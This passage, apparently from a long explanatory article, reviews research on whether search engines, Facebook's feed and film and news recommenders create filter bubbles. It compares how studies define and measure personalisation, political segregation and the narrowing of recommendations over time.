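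The economists traced those differences to two main causes. Google favoured websites that an account had visited before, and it favoured local news sites. Krafft and colleagues exclude both from their definition of personalisation. They leave out items the user has clicked on before, because the user has already chosen them, and they classify results aimed at a whole city or region as "regionalization", which reaches too many people to create a personal bubble. Under the German study's definition, much of the difference the economists found between the American accounts would not count as personalisation.

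Both definitions are reasonable, but Pariser's book favours the broader one. He listed location among the signals, and his you-loop depends on past clicks, so a definition that excludes websites the user has already visited leaves out much of the loop. However, he feared that people would see their own opinions reflected, and the American results count against this. The economists scored every page for political slant, from -100 for the most liberal to 100 for the most conservative. The account's own politics made no significant difference, but the city's politics did. A Democratic account in a Republican city got more conservative results than one in a Democratic city, mainly because local news sites leaned that way.

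According to the economists, a preference for familiar websites does not tilt the page towards the user's side, because highly partisan sites almost never reach the first page, whoever is searching. The familiar sites that do move up are popular and fairly centrist. The economists compare this to when people bought newspapers that they knew and that their neighbours read.

A study's finding can also depend on how much similarity the researchers require. For *More of the Same?* (2023), Nechushtai, Zamith and Lewis asked 1,598 Americans to search for "immigration", "crime", "Trump" or "state Republicans" in May 2019 on Google, Google News and three other platforms, and to report the top three results. They say that no natural threshold exists for calling results homogeneous, so they rated homogeneity as high if three of the four most common sources were the same for liberals, moderates and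 conservatives. By that test, it was high on all five platforms. When they compared regions instead, Google's ordinary search results were only moderately homogeneous, since "state Republicans" led people to their own state's party. YouTube also fell into the moderate class on one search term, but the researchers reclassified it as high because the deciding source had appeared so rarely.

Their threshold applies to groups. If half the liberals saw only outlets A and B and the other half saw only C and D, and conservatives split the same way, all four outlets would be equally common in both groups. Homogeneity would be high, although many pairs of people would have seen no outlet in common. The actual results were far from this. On Google News, 94 per cent of liberals and 85 per cent of conservatives who searched for "immigration" got a link to the New York Times. Still, the test shows that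 political camps get the same sources and is weaker evidence about individuals, who are the subject of Pariser's definition.

DuckDuckGo, a search engine that competes with Google and so has an interest in the answer, defines the filter bubble in *Measuring the "Filter Bubble"* as "the manipulation of your search results based on your personal data". It accused Google of this in 2018. Search Engine Land's *DuckDuckGo study says Google search personalization perpetuating filter bubble* reported that Google's spokesman Danny Sullivan responded that there was very little personalisation, though results did differ by location and language. Whether his response contradicts the accusation depends on whether a person's location counts as "personal data" under DuckDuckGo's definition.

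These figures cover Google from 2016 to 2021. Krafft and colleagues warn that the degree of personalisation could change over time, and they offered their plug-in as a way to monitor it.

### Choosing links and choosing words

In all of these audits the researchers chose the search terms, and almost none recorded what people would have done with the results. Robertson and colleagues (2023) avoided both problems in their study of partisan news on Google Search by recording what Google showed Americans in their ordinary searches around the 2018 and 2020 elections, and which links they opened. In both years, participants' choices contained more news from sources that matched their politics, and more from unreliable sources, than their search results did, so consumption was more one-sided than exposure. This counts against the idea that Google was leading people to partisan news they would not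 have picked themselves.

Showing everyone the same results for the same query does not make those results neutral, because people shape what they see by choosing what to type. If an admirer searches for "Merkel achievements" and a critic for "Merkel failures", Google can treat them exactly alike and still give them very different pages. An audit that gives everyone the same search terms cannot detect this.

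*The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 experiments with 9,906 participants. The researchers first asked people for their beliefs about six subjects, including caffeine, crime rates and nuclear energy, and for a search term they would use to learn more. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis rated which way each term leaned. Depending on the subject, 9 to 34 per cent of the terms leaned one way or the other. The lean correlated weakly with people's prior beliefs, at 0.13 to 0.24, where 1 is a perfect match. In a separate experiment, people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, and the correlation was 0.34. Only 8 per cent of them said they had worded the search to confirm what they believed.

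The researchers then randomly assigned participants to search Google for either "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards the two groups' opinions differed by 1.39 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen person from the "good" group would be more favourable than one from the "bad" group about 84 per cent of the time. For crime rates the gap was much smaller, at 0.29 standard deviations. To check whether the search terms alone had influenced people, Leung and Urminsky gave another 251 people differently worded searches about caffeine but showed them all the same results. Their beliefs did not differ, so the search results had changed people's opinions in the earlier tests.

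These gaps overstate everyday differences, because the experimenters imposed opposite queries and most people's own queries lean neither way. In a fairer test, half of 751 participants searched for caffeine in their own words and the other half had to search for "caffeine health benefits and risks". In the first group, a one-point difference in prior belief predicted a difference of 0.64 points after the search, and in the second 0.55. So the broad query only modestly weakened the influence of earlier beliefs, which largely persisted in both groups. Nechushtai and colleagues mention a 2022 study by Trielli and Diakopoulos, who found that Google gave people common results even when they used different search terms. The narrow search effect probably varies a lot with the subject, and Leung and Urminsky expect it to be weaker where people hold strong views.

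The effect persisted when software wrote an answer instead of listing links. In an experiment with ChatGPT, people who read the reply to a one-sided question shifted their beliefs toward that side, even though the reply mentioned the other side. Microsoft's Bing search engine, which by then used a language model, sometimes rewrote one-sided searches as balanced ones, turning "nuclear energy is good" into "nuclear energy pros and cons", but the effect on beliefs about caffeine remained.

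Differences in results that come from the words people type are not a filter bubble if the definition requires personalisation, as DuckDuckGo's and Krafft and colleagues' do. Leung and Urminsky stress that the effect arises even when a search engine treats everyone alike, so that two people who type the same words get the same page. The Amsterdam group's definition also excludes it, because the user does the selecting, although few people who type "caffeine health risks" think of themselves as selecting a point of view.

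If a filter bubble is defined only by what reaches a person, a narrow search can produce one. Someone who searches for the risks of caffeine and gets ten pages about risks has focused exposure, whatever the cause. The narrow search effect also behaves like one of Nguyen's bubbles, because people responded when they saw the missing evidence. Leung and Urminsky built a search engine that secretly returned broader results than people had asked for. These people ended up with different beliefs from those who got results for their own search terms, and they rated the broader pages just as useful and relevant.

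## Facebook and web browsing: how much opposing political content reaches people?

Pariser's second story, in which links from conservative friends vanished from his Facebook feed, implies a different definition of the filter bubble from the one the search audits tested. Under this definition, a person is in a bubble if too little content from the other political side reaches them, so two people with identical feeds could both be in one. Judging what is too little requires a baseline, and researchers have compared what people see on Facebook with what random users share, what their own friends share, and what a chronological feed shows.

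### Facebook's own study, stage by stage

Three Facebook researchers ran the first large test. In *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015) studied 10.1 million American users who stated their politics on their profiles. They took links shared in the six months from July 2014, used a classifier to separate hard news, such as politics and world affairs, from sport and entertainment, and kept the 226,000 hard-news links that at least 20 of these users had shared.

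The Facebook study rated each story's politics by averaging the stated views of the people who shared it. An article shared by three liberals, a moderate and a conservative comes out as mildly liberal. A story is "cross-cutting" for a conservative if liberals are more likely to share it, and vice versa. The score depends on who shares a story, so a neutral report shared mostly by liberals counts as liberal.

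The team then followed the cross-cutting share of hard news from what everybody shares to what people click:

| Stage | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| If people got news from random others | 45% | 40% |
| What their friends shared | 24% | 35% |
| What appeared in their feeds | 22% | 33% |
| What they clicked | 20% | 29% |

The paper gives only the first two rows as numbers. The other two come from a company blog post about the study, *Exposure to Diverse Information on Facebook* (Bakshy, Adamic and Messing, 2015). The post puts the friends' figures a point lower than the paper does, at 23 and 34 percent, so ranking lowered the cross-cutting share by about one point in each group.

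Friendship accounts for the largest drop in opposing news among liberals, whose friends shared about half as much of it as random users would have. For conservatives, the drop between random sharing and friends' posts was only five percentage points, about the same as the later drop between feed and clicks. These are averages, and people's networks varied a great deal. For a quarter of users, fewer than 9 per cent of the friends who stated their politics were from the other side.

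Almost nobody in the study was in a filter bubble in the literal sense of seeing no cross-cutting stories. Among people whose friends shared at least one cross-cutting story and one agreeable story, 96 per cent saw at least one cross-cutting story in their feeds and 54 per cent clicked on one. For agreeable stories, the figures were 99 and 87 per cent.

### Where "5 to 8 per cent" and "15 per cent" come from

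The percentage of political stories that oppose a user's views depends on which stories are counted. Suppose 40% of all political stories on Facebook oppose a woman's views. Among the stories her friends post, the share is 30%. Ranking lowers it to 28% in her feed, and among the stories she clicks it is 24%.

Ranking has removed 2 of the 30 opposing stories her friends posted, or 7 per cent. The 28 left in her feed are 30 per cent fewer than the 40 she would get from random sharing. The 7 per cent is an estimate of the software's effect alone, while the 30 per cent also includes the effect of her friendships, which account for 10 of the 12 missing stories. Her filter bubble is therefore slight if the term means something software does, but much larger if it means a shortage of opposing content, whatever the cause.

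Random sharing is an artificial baseline because, as Bakshy and colleagues point out, nobody gets news from random strangers. But it captures the effect of having like-minded friends, which a baseline of friends' posts leaves out. In the real data, the proportion of opposing news in liberals' feeds was about half what random sharing would have produced, but only slightly lower than the proportion among their friends' posts.

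Bakshy and colleagues used a third measure, which compared an opposing story's chance of appearing in the feed with an agreeable story's chance. Suppose the woman's friends posted 400 political stories, 120 opposing and 280 agreeable, and her feed showed 28 of the opposing stories and 72 of the agreeable ones. An opposing story had a 23.3 per cent chance of appearing (28 ÷ 120) and an agreeable one had a 25.7 per cent chance (72 ÷ 280), so the opposing story was about 9 per cent less likely to appear. For real users, they found a difference of 8 per cent for liberals and 5 per cent for conservatives.

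These percentages measure how much less likely opposing stories were to appear in the feed than agreeable ones. Later writers often misreport them as meaning that Facebook hid one opposing story in 13 from liberals and one in 20 from conservatives. The feed left out about three-quarters of all hard-news stories, including agreeable ones. Of 3.8 billion occasions on which a friend shared a hard-news link, only 903 million ended with the link on the user's screen.

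The 15 per cent figure comes from a short editorial summary that the journal *Science* published with the paper. According to the summary, ranking reduced the cross-cutting content people encountered by roughly 15 per cent, and people clicked through to 70 per cent less of it. Neither number appears in the paper's text, and its results are inconsistent with both. Across all users, 28.5 per cent of the hard news in their feeds was cross-cutting. If users had been 70 per cent less likely to click on these stories than on agreeable ones, the stories would have made up about 11 per cent of their clicks, but they made up 24.9 per cent. *Science* did not explain its numbers, so 5 and 8 per cent are the better figures to quote.

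### Who was in the sample, and whether choice and software can compete

Christian Sandvig of the University of Michigan raised the best-known objections on the day the paper appeared, in Social Media Collective's *The Facebook "It's Not Our Fault" Study* (2015). Only 9 per cent of Facebook users stated their politics, and the researchers could interpret 46 per cent of those statements, leaving about 4 per cent of users. People who announce their politics probably read political news differently from other users. Bakshy told Quartz, in *Facebook's "proof" that it's not a political echo chamber should be taken with a pinch of salt*, that the team had chosen "the complete subpopulation of users for which we could answer our question".

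In a follow-up post, *Ideologically diverse news, an agenda for future research* (2015), the Facebook researchers put the proportion at 25 per cent because they counted only active adult users. They agreed that the data could not describe the whole public or people without strong opinions. They also reported a preliminary finding that users with a weaker stated affiliation had more cross-cutting content at every stage. This suggests that the rest of Facebook's users saw more opposing news than the sample did, but it does not show whether ranking affected them more or less.

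Sandvig also objected to the study's main conclusion, that people's own choices limited their exposure to opposing news more than the algorithm did. He argued that users choose from what the algorithm has already filtered, so the two happen in sequence and cannot be weighed against each other. He compared the conclusion to studying coal miners who smoke and concluding that the mine was harmless because smoking was worse. Fortune (2015) reported the same complaint, that the ranking magnifies a tendency people already have.

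The objection is sound as far as blame is concerned, because ranking depends partly on past clicks and later choices depend on what ranking shows people. A researcher can still measure how far the share of opposing news falls at each step, but the paper's own figures support its conclusion about choice only for some users. Conservatives were 17 per cent less likely to click on a cross-cutting story than on an agreeable one, while the figure for ranking was 5 per cent. For liberals, the figures were 6 per cent for clicking and 8 per cent for ranking. Pariser, in a response that Gizmodo carried, called it "a pretty big deal" that the algorithm's narrowing effect was nearly as strong as people's own avoidance.

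Bakshy and colleagues' ranking and click percentages both leave out the effect of where the algorithm places a story in the feed. The ranking figures measure only whether a story reached the screen, and the click figures are adjusted for position because people click more on links near the top. If Facebook tended to place opposing stories lower down, the lost clicks would count as neither the algorithm's effect nor the user's.

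Sandvig quotes the early online version of the paper, in which the researchers wrote that they "conclusively establish" the greater role of choice on Facebook. In the printed version, they limited the claim to "the population under study here". In a 2023 blog post, *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, Messing also conceded that the statement about choice had ignored the possible influence of Facebook's friend recommendations. These may help determine who a user's friends are, so the friends' baseline may not be free of software influence either.

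### Routes to the news: more distance and more contact

Most people also read news outside Facebook. *Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Online News Consumption* (Flaxman, Goel and Rao, 2016) compares four ways of reaching an article: going straight to a news site, following a link from social media or web-based email, using a search engine, and using Google News. The data came from Americans who had installed a Microsoft toolbar in Internet Explorer and agreed to share their browsing records. Of these 1.2 million people, the researchers kept the 50,383 who had read at least ten substantive news articles and two opinion pieces between March and May 2013.

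Each outlet's "conservative share" is the estimated proportion of its readers who voted Republican in the latest presidential election. Among the 20 most popular outlets, it ranged from 0.30 for the BBC to 0.61 for the right-wing site Newsmax. A person's score is the typical score of the outlets they read, and segregation is the typical distance between the scores of two people picked at random. Segregation is calculated as the square root of the expected squared distance, which equals √2 times the standard deviation of people's scores. For news that people reached directly, the standard deviation was 0.076, so segregation was about 0.11, the distance between ABC News (0.48) and Fox News (0.59).

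| Route to the article | Segregation, news reports | Segregation, opinion pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Google News | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Direct visit | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Social media | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Search engine | 0.12 | 0.20 |

People were further apart when they arrived through social media or search than when they visited sites directly, which on its own would support Pariser. But Flaxman and colleagues also measured the share of each person's partisan reading that came from the side they read less, and this too was higher for social media and search.

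Social media can increase both the differences between people's news reading and the variety within each person's. Suppose Ann reads only USA Today (0.47) and Bob reads only NBC News (0.50), so they are 0.03 apart. On social media, Ann follows links to the New York Times (0.31), the Huffington Post (0.35) and Fox News (0.59), for an average of 0.42. Bob follows links to CNN (0.42), Fox News and Newsmax, for an average of 0.54. Their averages are now 0.12 apart, four times as far as before, but Ann has read a conservative outlet and Bob a liberal-leaning one.

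Direct visits made up 79 per cent of news reading and 67 per cent of opinion reading, which kept the overall effect of the newer routes small. People's reading was also narrowest on direct visits. About 78 per cent of users got most of their news from a single publication, and people other than centrists got less than 5 per cent of their partisan reading from the opposing side. Flaxman and colleagues write that nearly all their users lived in "so-called echo chambers", though mostly ones built around mainstream outlets such as the New York Times and Fox News. Someone who opens the same newspaper's homepage every morning has chosen it, so this is not a filter bubble in Pariser's sense. But by a definition that considers only how much opposing content a person reads, this reader is more isolated from opposing views than a heavy user of social media.

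The number of people counted as segregated also depends on where researchers draw the line between partisan and mainstream news, so *Quantifying partisan news diets in Web and TV audiences* reports a range. Its lenient definition of partisan online news covers outlets further left than the Guardian or further right than Fox News, while its strict definition covers only those further left than Slate or further right than Breitbart.

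The browsing records include the pages people opened but not the ones they passed over, so Flaxman and colleagues could not tell whether like-minded friends, ranking or the readers' own selection produced the extra ideological distance on social media. They also doubted whether the question had a single answer, because the effect depends on the baseline. Social media use could be compared with a world without social media, or with one person staying off a site that everyone else uses. In a world without social media, publishers and everybody's friends would presumably behave differently too.

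### The 2020 election: websites or articles?

In a much larger study of the 2020 American election, academics worked with researchers at Meta, Facebook's parent company. González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, used aggregated data on 208 million users. Their baseline was all the political news a user could have seen, including posts from friends, pages and groups. They compared this with what appeared after ranking and what people engaged with. Segregation was high and rose at each step. Only conservatives saw a substantial part of the political news, with no equivalent on the liberal side, and this part contained most of the stories that Meta's fact-checkers had rated as misinformation.

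Messing (2023), who had left Facebook by then, argued in a letter to *Science*, *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?*, that the increase in segregation from potential to actual exposure depended on counting by website. If liberals saw only left-wing YouTube videos and conservatives saw only right-wing ones, counting by website would show no segregation, because both groups use YouTube, while counting by individual link would show total segregation. When González-Bailón and colleagues counted by link, segregation was higher throughout, but there was no meaningful difference before and after ranking.

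Messing suggests in the longer blog post that Facebook's algorithm may have ranked links to mixed sites such as YouTube low. The feed would then contain a larger share of material from clearly partisan websites than the pool of posts it drew on, even if the individual stories were no more one-sided. He is right to prefer counting by link for this purpose, because people encounter stories, not websites, and González-Bailón and colleagues warned that counting by website understates segregation.

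In their reply, printed with the letter, González-Bailón and Lazer pointed out that the overall figure combines opposite effects. Even when they counted by link, ranking increased segregation in what users and pages shared, and greatly reduced it in what groups shared. By either count, audiences also became more sharply divided after ranking, and the one-sided cluster on the right grew. Messing considers the increase for users and pages small, and roughly consistent with the 2015 result, which had covered only what users shared. So the two studies are closer than their conclusions suggest. Changing which posts count as available can make the ranking effect appear or vanish.

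The letters also disagree about an experiment that used another baseline, a chronological feed, which Guess and colleagues gave to some of about 23,000 users. The ranked feed contained more posts from like-minded sources than the chronological one, but those posts included family news and holiday pictures. Messing found in the supplementary tables that the ranked feed contained less political content from like-minded sources. González-Bailón and Lazer replied that the experiment was not designed to compare what users could have seen with what they did see.

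### A feed made mostly of like-minded sources

Another team in the same project classified the sources in people's feeds instead of the stories. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, used a Facebook classifier to estimate each user's politics and scored pages and groups by their audiences. Everything from a like-minded friend counted as like-minded, whatever its topic. In the summer of 2020 the median user got 50.4 per cent of the feed from like-minded sources and 14.7 per cent from opposing ones, with the rest from sources in between. Political content and news each made up about 7 per cent of what the median user saw.

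Nyhan and colleagues consider extreme cases infrequent because only 20.6 per cent of users got more than three-quarters of their feed from like-minded sources, but that is about 48 million of the 231 million Americans who use Facebook each month. With a threshold of half the feed, the proportion would have been 51 per cent. Neither figure is compared with a baseline, such as random sharing or friends' posts, so neither shows how much of the imbalance was due to ranking.

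From September to December 2020, the team also pushed down posts from like-minded sources in the feeds of about half of 23,377 volunteers, as far as it could without nearly emptying some feeds. The like-minded share fell to 36.2 per cent, compared with 53.7 per cent in the control group. Opposing sources filled less than half of the gap, rising from 20.7 to 27.9 per cent, while sources in between rose from 25.6 to 35.9 per cent. A platform can easily reduce like-minded posts, but it can increase opposing ones only for people who are connected to enough opposing sources.

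The researchers detected no effect on eight measures of political attitude, including hostility to the other party and belief in false claims, and could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. They caution that three months cannot undo years of earlier use, and that adding like-minded content might have a larger effect than removing it. These results concern a harm that people attribute to filter bubbles, and a person can have very little opposing content in their feed without their opinions changing.

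### Different articles from the same newspaper

The dispute has since moved from websites and links to how to judge a story's slant. Most of the studies above inferred slant from a story's audience. In *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2026) judged the text instead. They trained a language model on 3,033 articles that experts had rated from very left-wing to very right-wing, then had it rate about a million articles that roughly 100 leading American outlets published in 2019. About 70 per cent of the variation in slant was between articles from the same outlet.

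They combined these ratings with data on which articles Facebook users had seen and clicked. The average article Republicans clicked was to the right of the average article Democrats clicked by 89 per cent of the distance between the New York Times and Fox News. This gap was 53 per cent larger than when they gave every article its outlet's average slant. Studies that score only outlets, as Flaxman and colleagues did, may therefore understate how much people's reading differs.

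Most of the gap existed before anyone clicked, since the gap in what people saw was 83 per cent of the gap in what they clicked. This seems to reverse the 2015 conclusion about choice because the two studies made different comparisons, and *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) had already described the 2015 and 2020 studies as reaching contrary conclusions. Bakshy and colleagues compared clicking with ranking alone, while Braghieri and colleagues compared it with everything that comes before the click, including friends and followed pages. For the invented woman, the figure fell by 16, from 40 under random sharing to 24 in clicks. Of that drop, 12 (75 per cent) came before she clicked on anything, and her ranking algorithm was responsible for only 2.

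Braghieri and colleagues used the 2015 study's data on friendships to estimate that a feed showing only what friends shared would produce at least 60 per cent of the gap in what people saw. They describe this calculation as rough, and it does not separate the remaining contributions of followed pages, ranking and other features of the feed.

The comparison of routes also differed from the 2013 results. In browsing records from late 2019, the gap between registered Republicans and Democrats on a five-point scale was 0.52 points for reading that began on social media, 0.50 for reading that began on an outlet's homepage, and only 0.10 for reading that began on a search engine. Flaxman and colleagues had found the greatest distance for search engines. Besides being six years apart, the studies used different measures. The later one compared party members, while Flaxman and colleagues measured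 the distance between any two readers, who may differ without belonging to different parties.

The gap between what Republicans and Democrats read was similar on social media and homepages, but it arose in different ways. When Braghieri and colleagues compared Republicans and Democrats reading the same outlet, the gap almost disappeared for homepage visitors, at 0.01. For social media it was 0.12, though the statistical support for that figure is weak. Homepage visitors from the two parties choose different newspapers, but those who read the same newspaper read similar articles. On social media, they seem to get different articles even from the same newspaper.

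All these Facebook data date from 2020 or earlier. González-Bailón and Lazer note that the company has since begun adding posts that its algorithm selects from outside a user's friends, pages and groups. Friends' posts can't serve as a baseline for these additions, because the algorithm chooses which posts are available as well as their order.

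## Films and online news: does one person's range shrink over time?

The Facebook studies compared what reached people with what could have reached them during the same months, but Pariser's you-loop is a claim about how one person's feed changes over time. *What Are Filter Bubbles Really?* makes that claim measurable by defining a filter bubble as a fall in the diversity of a user's recommendations over time, caused by those who run or shape the system. Testing it requires records of the same people over a long period, which few outsiders have. Computer scientists at the University of Minnesota had them because they run MovieLens, a website where people rate films and get recommendations for more.

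### Ten films at a time

MovieLens recommended films by collaborative filtering, which here meant matching films that the same people tended to rate highly. Nguyen, Hui and colleagues (2014), in *Exploring the filter bubble*, asked whether the recommended films became more alike as a person went on using the site, and whether the films the person rated did too. (Tien Nguyen, the lead author, is a computer scientist and not the philosopher who wrote about epistemic bubbles.)

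To measure how different two films are, the team used the tag genome, a dataset that scores each film on more than a thousand tags according to how well each tag describes it. The usual method compares ratings, so that two films are close if the same people like both. As Nguyen (2014) points out in a blog post about the study, this doesn't measure how similar the films' content is. It would also have been an odd way to study a recommender that itself picks films by looking for correlated ratings.

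In an example with only three tags, for space battles, romance and melancholy, film A scores 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, film B scores 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, and film C scores 0.1, 0.9 and 0.6. If the scores are coordinates, the distance between A and B is √(0.1² + 0.1² + 0²), or about 0.14, and the distance between A and C is √(0.8² + 0.8² + 0.4²), or 1.2. B and C are 1.07 apart, so the average distance between the three films is 0.80. Someone who watches A, B and another space adventure much like them would have an average close to 0.14. A person whose average keeps falling from one set of films to the next is watching a narrower range.

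The sets were blocks of ten consecutive ratings. Before cutting a user's history into blocks, the team threw away the first 15 ratings, because MovieLens suggests those films to learn a newcomer's taste. The team also threw away ratings from the next three months, when people may still be entering films they saw before joining and the site has little data about them. A user with 78 ratings, 15 of them at sign-up and 20 in the next three months, would have 43 left, enough for four blocks, and the last three ratings would be dropped.

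These precautions are sensible, but they remove the months in which a recommender's estimate of a person's taste probably changes fastest. If variety dropped sharply at the start and then levelled off, the study would have missed the drop. The blocks also count ratings, not viewings, and someone can rate a film years after seeing it.

To find out what difference the recommendations made, the team calculated how often each user had followed them. Users who had followed recommendations in at least half of their blocks became the "following group", and those who had never followed any became the "ignoring group". The team chose these cut-offs by plotting the percentages from highest to lowest and looking for natural breaks, and left everyone in between out of the comparison.

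The films that MovieLens recommended became slightly more alike over time, and so did the films that users rated. The range of films narrowed less for users who followed the recommendations than for those who ignored them, and the followers also gave the films higher ratings. In the doctoral dissertation *Enhancing User Experience With Recommender Systems Beyond Prediction Accuracies* (2016), Nguyen adds that the followers received more varied recommendations.

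Nguyen's explanation, in Communications of the ACM, is that most people hesitate to spend two or three hours on an unfamiliar film, but are more willing to take the risk when the system predicts with high confidence that they will like it. Pariser, by contrast, had argued that software which predicts ratings will favour safe films over risky ones. The two arguments are compatible, because a film with a high predicted rating may still be one that the viewer would never have picked alone.

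### Narrower than before, or narrower than other people

Suppose everyone's diversity score starts at 10, then falls to 8 among people who follow recommendations and to 7 among those who don't. A researcher who defines a filter bubble as a fall over time will compare 8 with 10 and conclude that the followers are in one. A researcher who compares the two groups will conclude that the recommender slowed the narrowing, since the followers lost two points and the others lost three. Both calculations are correct. If the definition also requires the recommender to have caused the fall, the followers are not in a bubble, because the people who didn't follow recommendations narrowed more.

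That last step assumes that the followers would have ended up at 7 if they had ignored the recommendations. But nobody assigned people to the two groups. Those who follow a website's suggestions may be more curious to begin with, and Nguyen's dissertation found that people with different personalities want different amounts of diversity. If the followers would have slipped only to 8.5 on their own, the recommender lowered their score by half a point, and comparing 8 with 7 would not reveal it. The ignoring group is also an imperfect baseline because its members used the site too and presumably saw some of its suggestions. Only randomly assigning who gets recommendations could settle the matter.

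The choice between the two comparisons also explains why both sides of the argument cite the same study. *Combating Fake News with Interpretable News Feed Algorithms* (2018) cites it as evidence that recommenders expose users to a narrower set of items over time. *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders* (2023), a field experiment on film recommendations, cites it for the tendency of such systems to "pigeonhole" people. Anwar and colleagues cite it as evidence that recommendations mitigate filter bubbles. The first two rely on the fall over time, while Anwar and colleagues rely on the comparison between groups.

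The same method has produced a different result for online shopping. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems on users* (2024) reports that Ge and colleagues divided shoppers into followers and others in the same way and found that the followers' clicks clustered more strongly over time. The survey attributes this to recommendations that shrink the range of goods on offer. The two results do not strictly conflict, because clustering concerns which shoppers resemble one another, whereas the MovieLens measure concerns the variety of one person's films. The survey also reports a music streaming study by Anderson and colleagues, in which people listened to a wider variety when they chose the songs themselves than when the algorithm chose. The study compares two ways of choosing and does not track anyone's range over time.

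Aridor and colleagues offer their simulation as an explanation of the MovieLens finding. In it, each person's range narrows even without recommendations. Recommendations widen each person's range but also make people more like one another.

### Two news websites

Most news stories, unlike films, are out of date within days, so a reader's recommendations change even if the reader and the software stay the same. In *Analysis and Modeling of Behavioral Changes in a News Service* (2018), Sonoda, Toriumi and colleagues worked with staff of Nikkei, a Japanese newspaper publisher. They grouped readers by how their behaviour had changed and found that some readers' range had widened. This group had a relatively large proportion of women and of people under forty. When the team simulated readers, diversity usually fell, but it fell less with collaborative filtering than with no recommendations, which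 matches the MovieLens result. The category a reader already liked best tended to grow at the expense of the others.

Simulations depend on their assumptions about how people read. The most direct test of the definition with real people is a 2023 study by Michiels and colleagues, which Albert and colleagues use as their example of research that looks for the bubble in exposure. Michiels and colleagues studied whether the variety of articles recommended to a reader decreased over time. To their knowledge, nobody had tested this before by following real readers of a news site. They used aggregated, anonymised data that two western European news websites had collected from readers who received articles through a collaborative filtering recommender.

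The researchers could not simply compare a reader's first week with the tenth, because too many other things change in between. Suppose a new reader gets articles on eight topics in an ordinary week. An election cuts three topics from everybody's recommendations for as long as it dominates the news, and each week after signing up reduces a reader's range by a tenth of a topic. Clara joins ten weeks before the election. In election week she gets 8 − 1 − 3 = 4 topics, half of what she started with, and anyone comparing her range before and after would attribute the whole drop to the recommender. Jonas joins in election week and gets 8 − 3 = 5. Since he and Clara face the same news, the one-topic difference between them comes from how long she has been a reader, and the other three topics she lost are due to the election.

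A regression makes this comparison for all readers at once. It is a statistical model that treats a quantity, here the variety of someone's recommendations, as a sum of separate contributions and estimates the size of each. In simplified form:

variety = starting level + effect of time since sign-up + effect of that week's news + effect of the reader's own changes + chance

Because people sign up on different dates, researchers can use the model to separate the effect of time since sign-up from the effect of the news. Changes in the reader are harder to deal with. Someone who has a baby may start reading mostly about childcare, and the recommendations will follow. If the model includes a term for what people have been reading, researchers can hold that constant and test whether the recommendations narrowed more than the reading did. In a you-loop, however, earlier recommendations partly determine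 what people read. If Clara turned to childcare because the site kept offering it, a model that holds her reading constant removes some of the effect the researchers are looking for. No regression on observed readers can solve this completely, and an experiment that gave some readers unpersonalised recommendations would do better.

Michiels and colleagues found a small decrease in the variety of topics offered to readers during the first weeks after they signed up, but no evidence of a decrease in political variety.

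The timing fits a system that starts with no data on a new user. It has to offer a broad mixture at first, and as the clicks come in it can drop the subjects the person ignores. A fall confined to the first weeks looks more like this initial adjustment than an ever-narrowing loop, which would continue. The MovieLens team could not have observed a fall like this because they discarded each user's first three months of data.

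By the definition Michiels and colleagues proposed, a small fall in topic variety is enough for a filter bubble if the recommender caused it. The results give a little reason to worry that readers will never come across an unfamiliar subject, but they don't support the concern that readers see only their own politics. "No evidence of a decrease" is weaker than evidence of no decrease, but it is still the finding that counts most against a political filter bubble on these two sites.

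Lien Michiels, the lead author, was also affiliated with Froomle, a company that sells recommenders to news publishers. Goethals, in *Avoiding the Filter Bubble*, an article on Froomle's website, describes the study as the company's own research and argues that filter bubbles are not inevitable. Froomle gains from a finding that news recommenders do little harm, which is a reason to want a replication by people without such ties. However, the study did report one result that was unwelcome to the company, and researchers without a link to the industry rarely get this kind of data. Goethals also gives a reason not to extend the result to social media. Editors can set rules for each block of recommendations on a publisher's site, such as how fresh the articles must be or which stories to promote, but a feed designed purely for engagement has no such rules.

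### What "any dimension" allows

Michiels and colleagues tested two kinds of diversity and found that one fell and the other did not. Their definition of a filter bubble counts a decrease in any dimension of diversity, so a single decrease is enough. An untested dimension, such as the number of regions in the news, might have fallen or risen.

When a study uses many measures of range, at least one is likely to fall by chance. Significance tests reduce the risk of mistaking such a fall for a real change, but don't remove it. Researchers commonly call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme no more than 5 per cent of the time. With twenty independent measures, the risk of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.

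The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, in which researchers divide the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests. With twenty tests, a fall would count only if it were so large that chance would produce it no more than 0.25 per cent of the time. This makes a real but modest fall easier to miss.

The dimensions can move in opposite directions even when the results aren't due to chance. In an experiment in which readers could adjust the recommender, their recommendations became both less extreme and less varied.

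### Handing readers the controls

Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, ran an experiment from September to December 2021. They used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to recruit Americans who had voted in 2020. Of the 850 people who filled in a screening survey, 595 passed a test of political knowledge and 146 took part. The team excluded those who failed attention checks, which left 102. Half of them, chosen at random, got a recommender with extra controls.

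The recommender drew on 35,000 political articles from 41 outlets. Each article had a rating from −2 (extreme liberal) to +2 (extreme conservative) and one or more of eleven topic labels, such as guns, taxes and abortion. Participants first answered questions about their opinions and interests, and the team used the answers to set up each person's recommendations. They then read 30 articles one at a time and voted each up or down, which took about an hour. The software updated its predictions after each vote.

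The control group could influence their recommendations only by voting. The other group could also open a page that showed each topic's current political balance and its share of their recommendations, with sliders to change both. For example, they could ask for more articles about taxes, or for articles on abortion from nearer the political centre. The page appeared automatically after every five articles and after three down-votes in a row.

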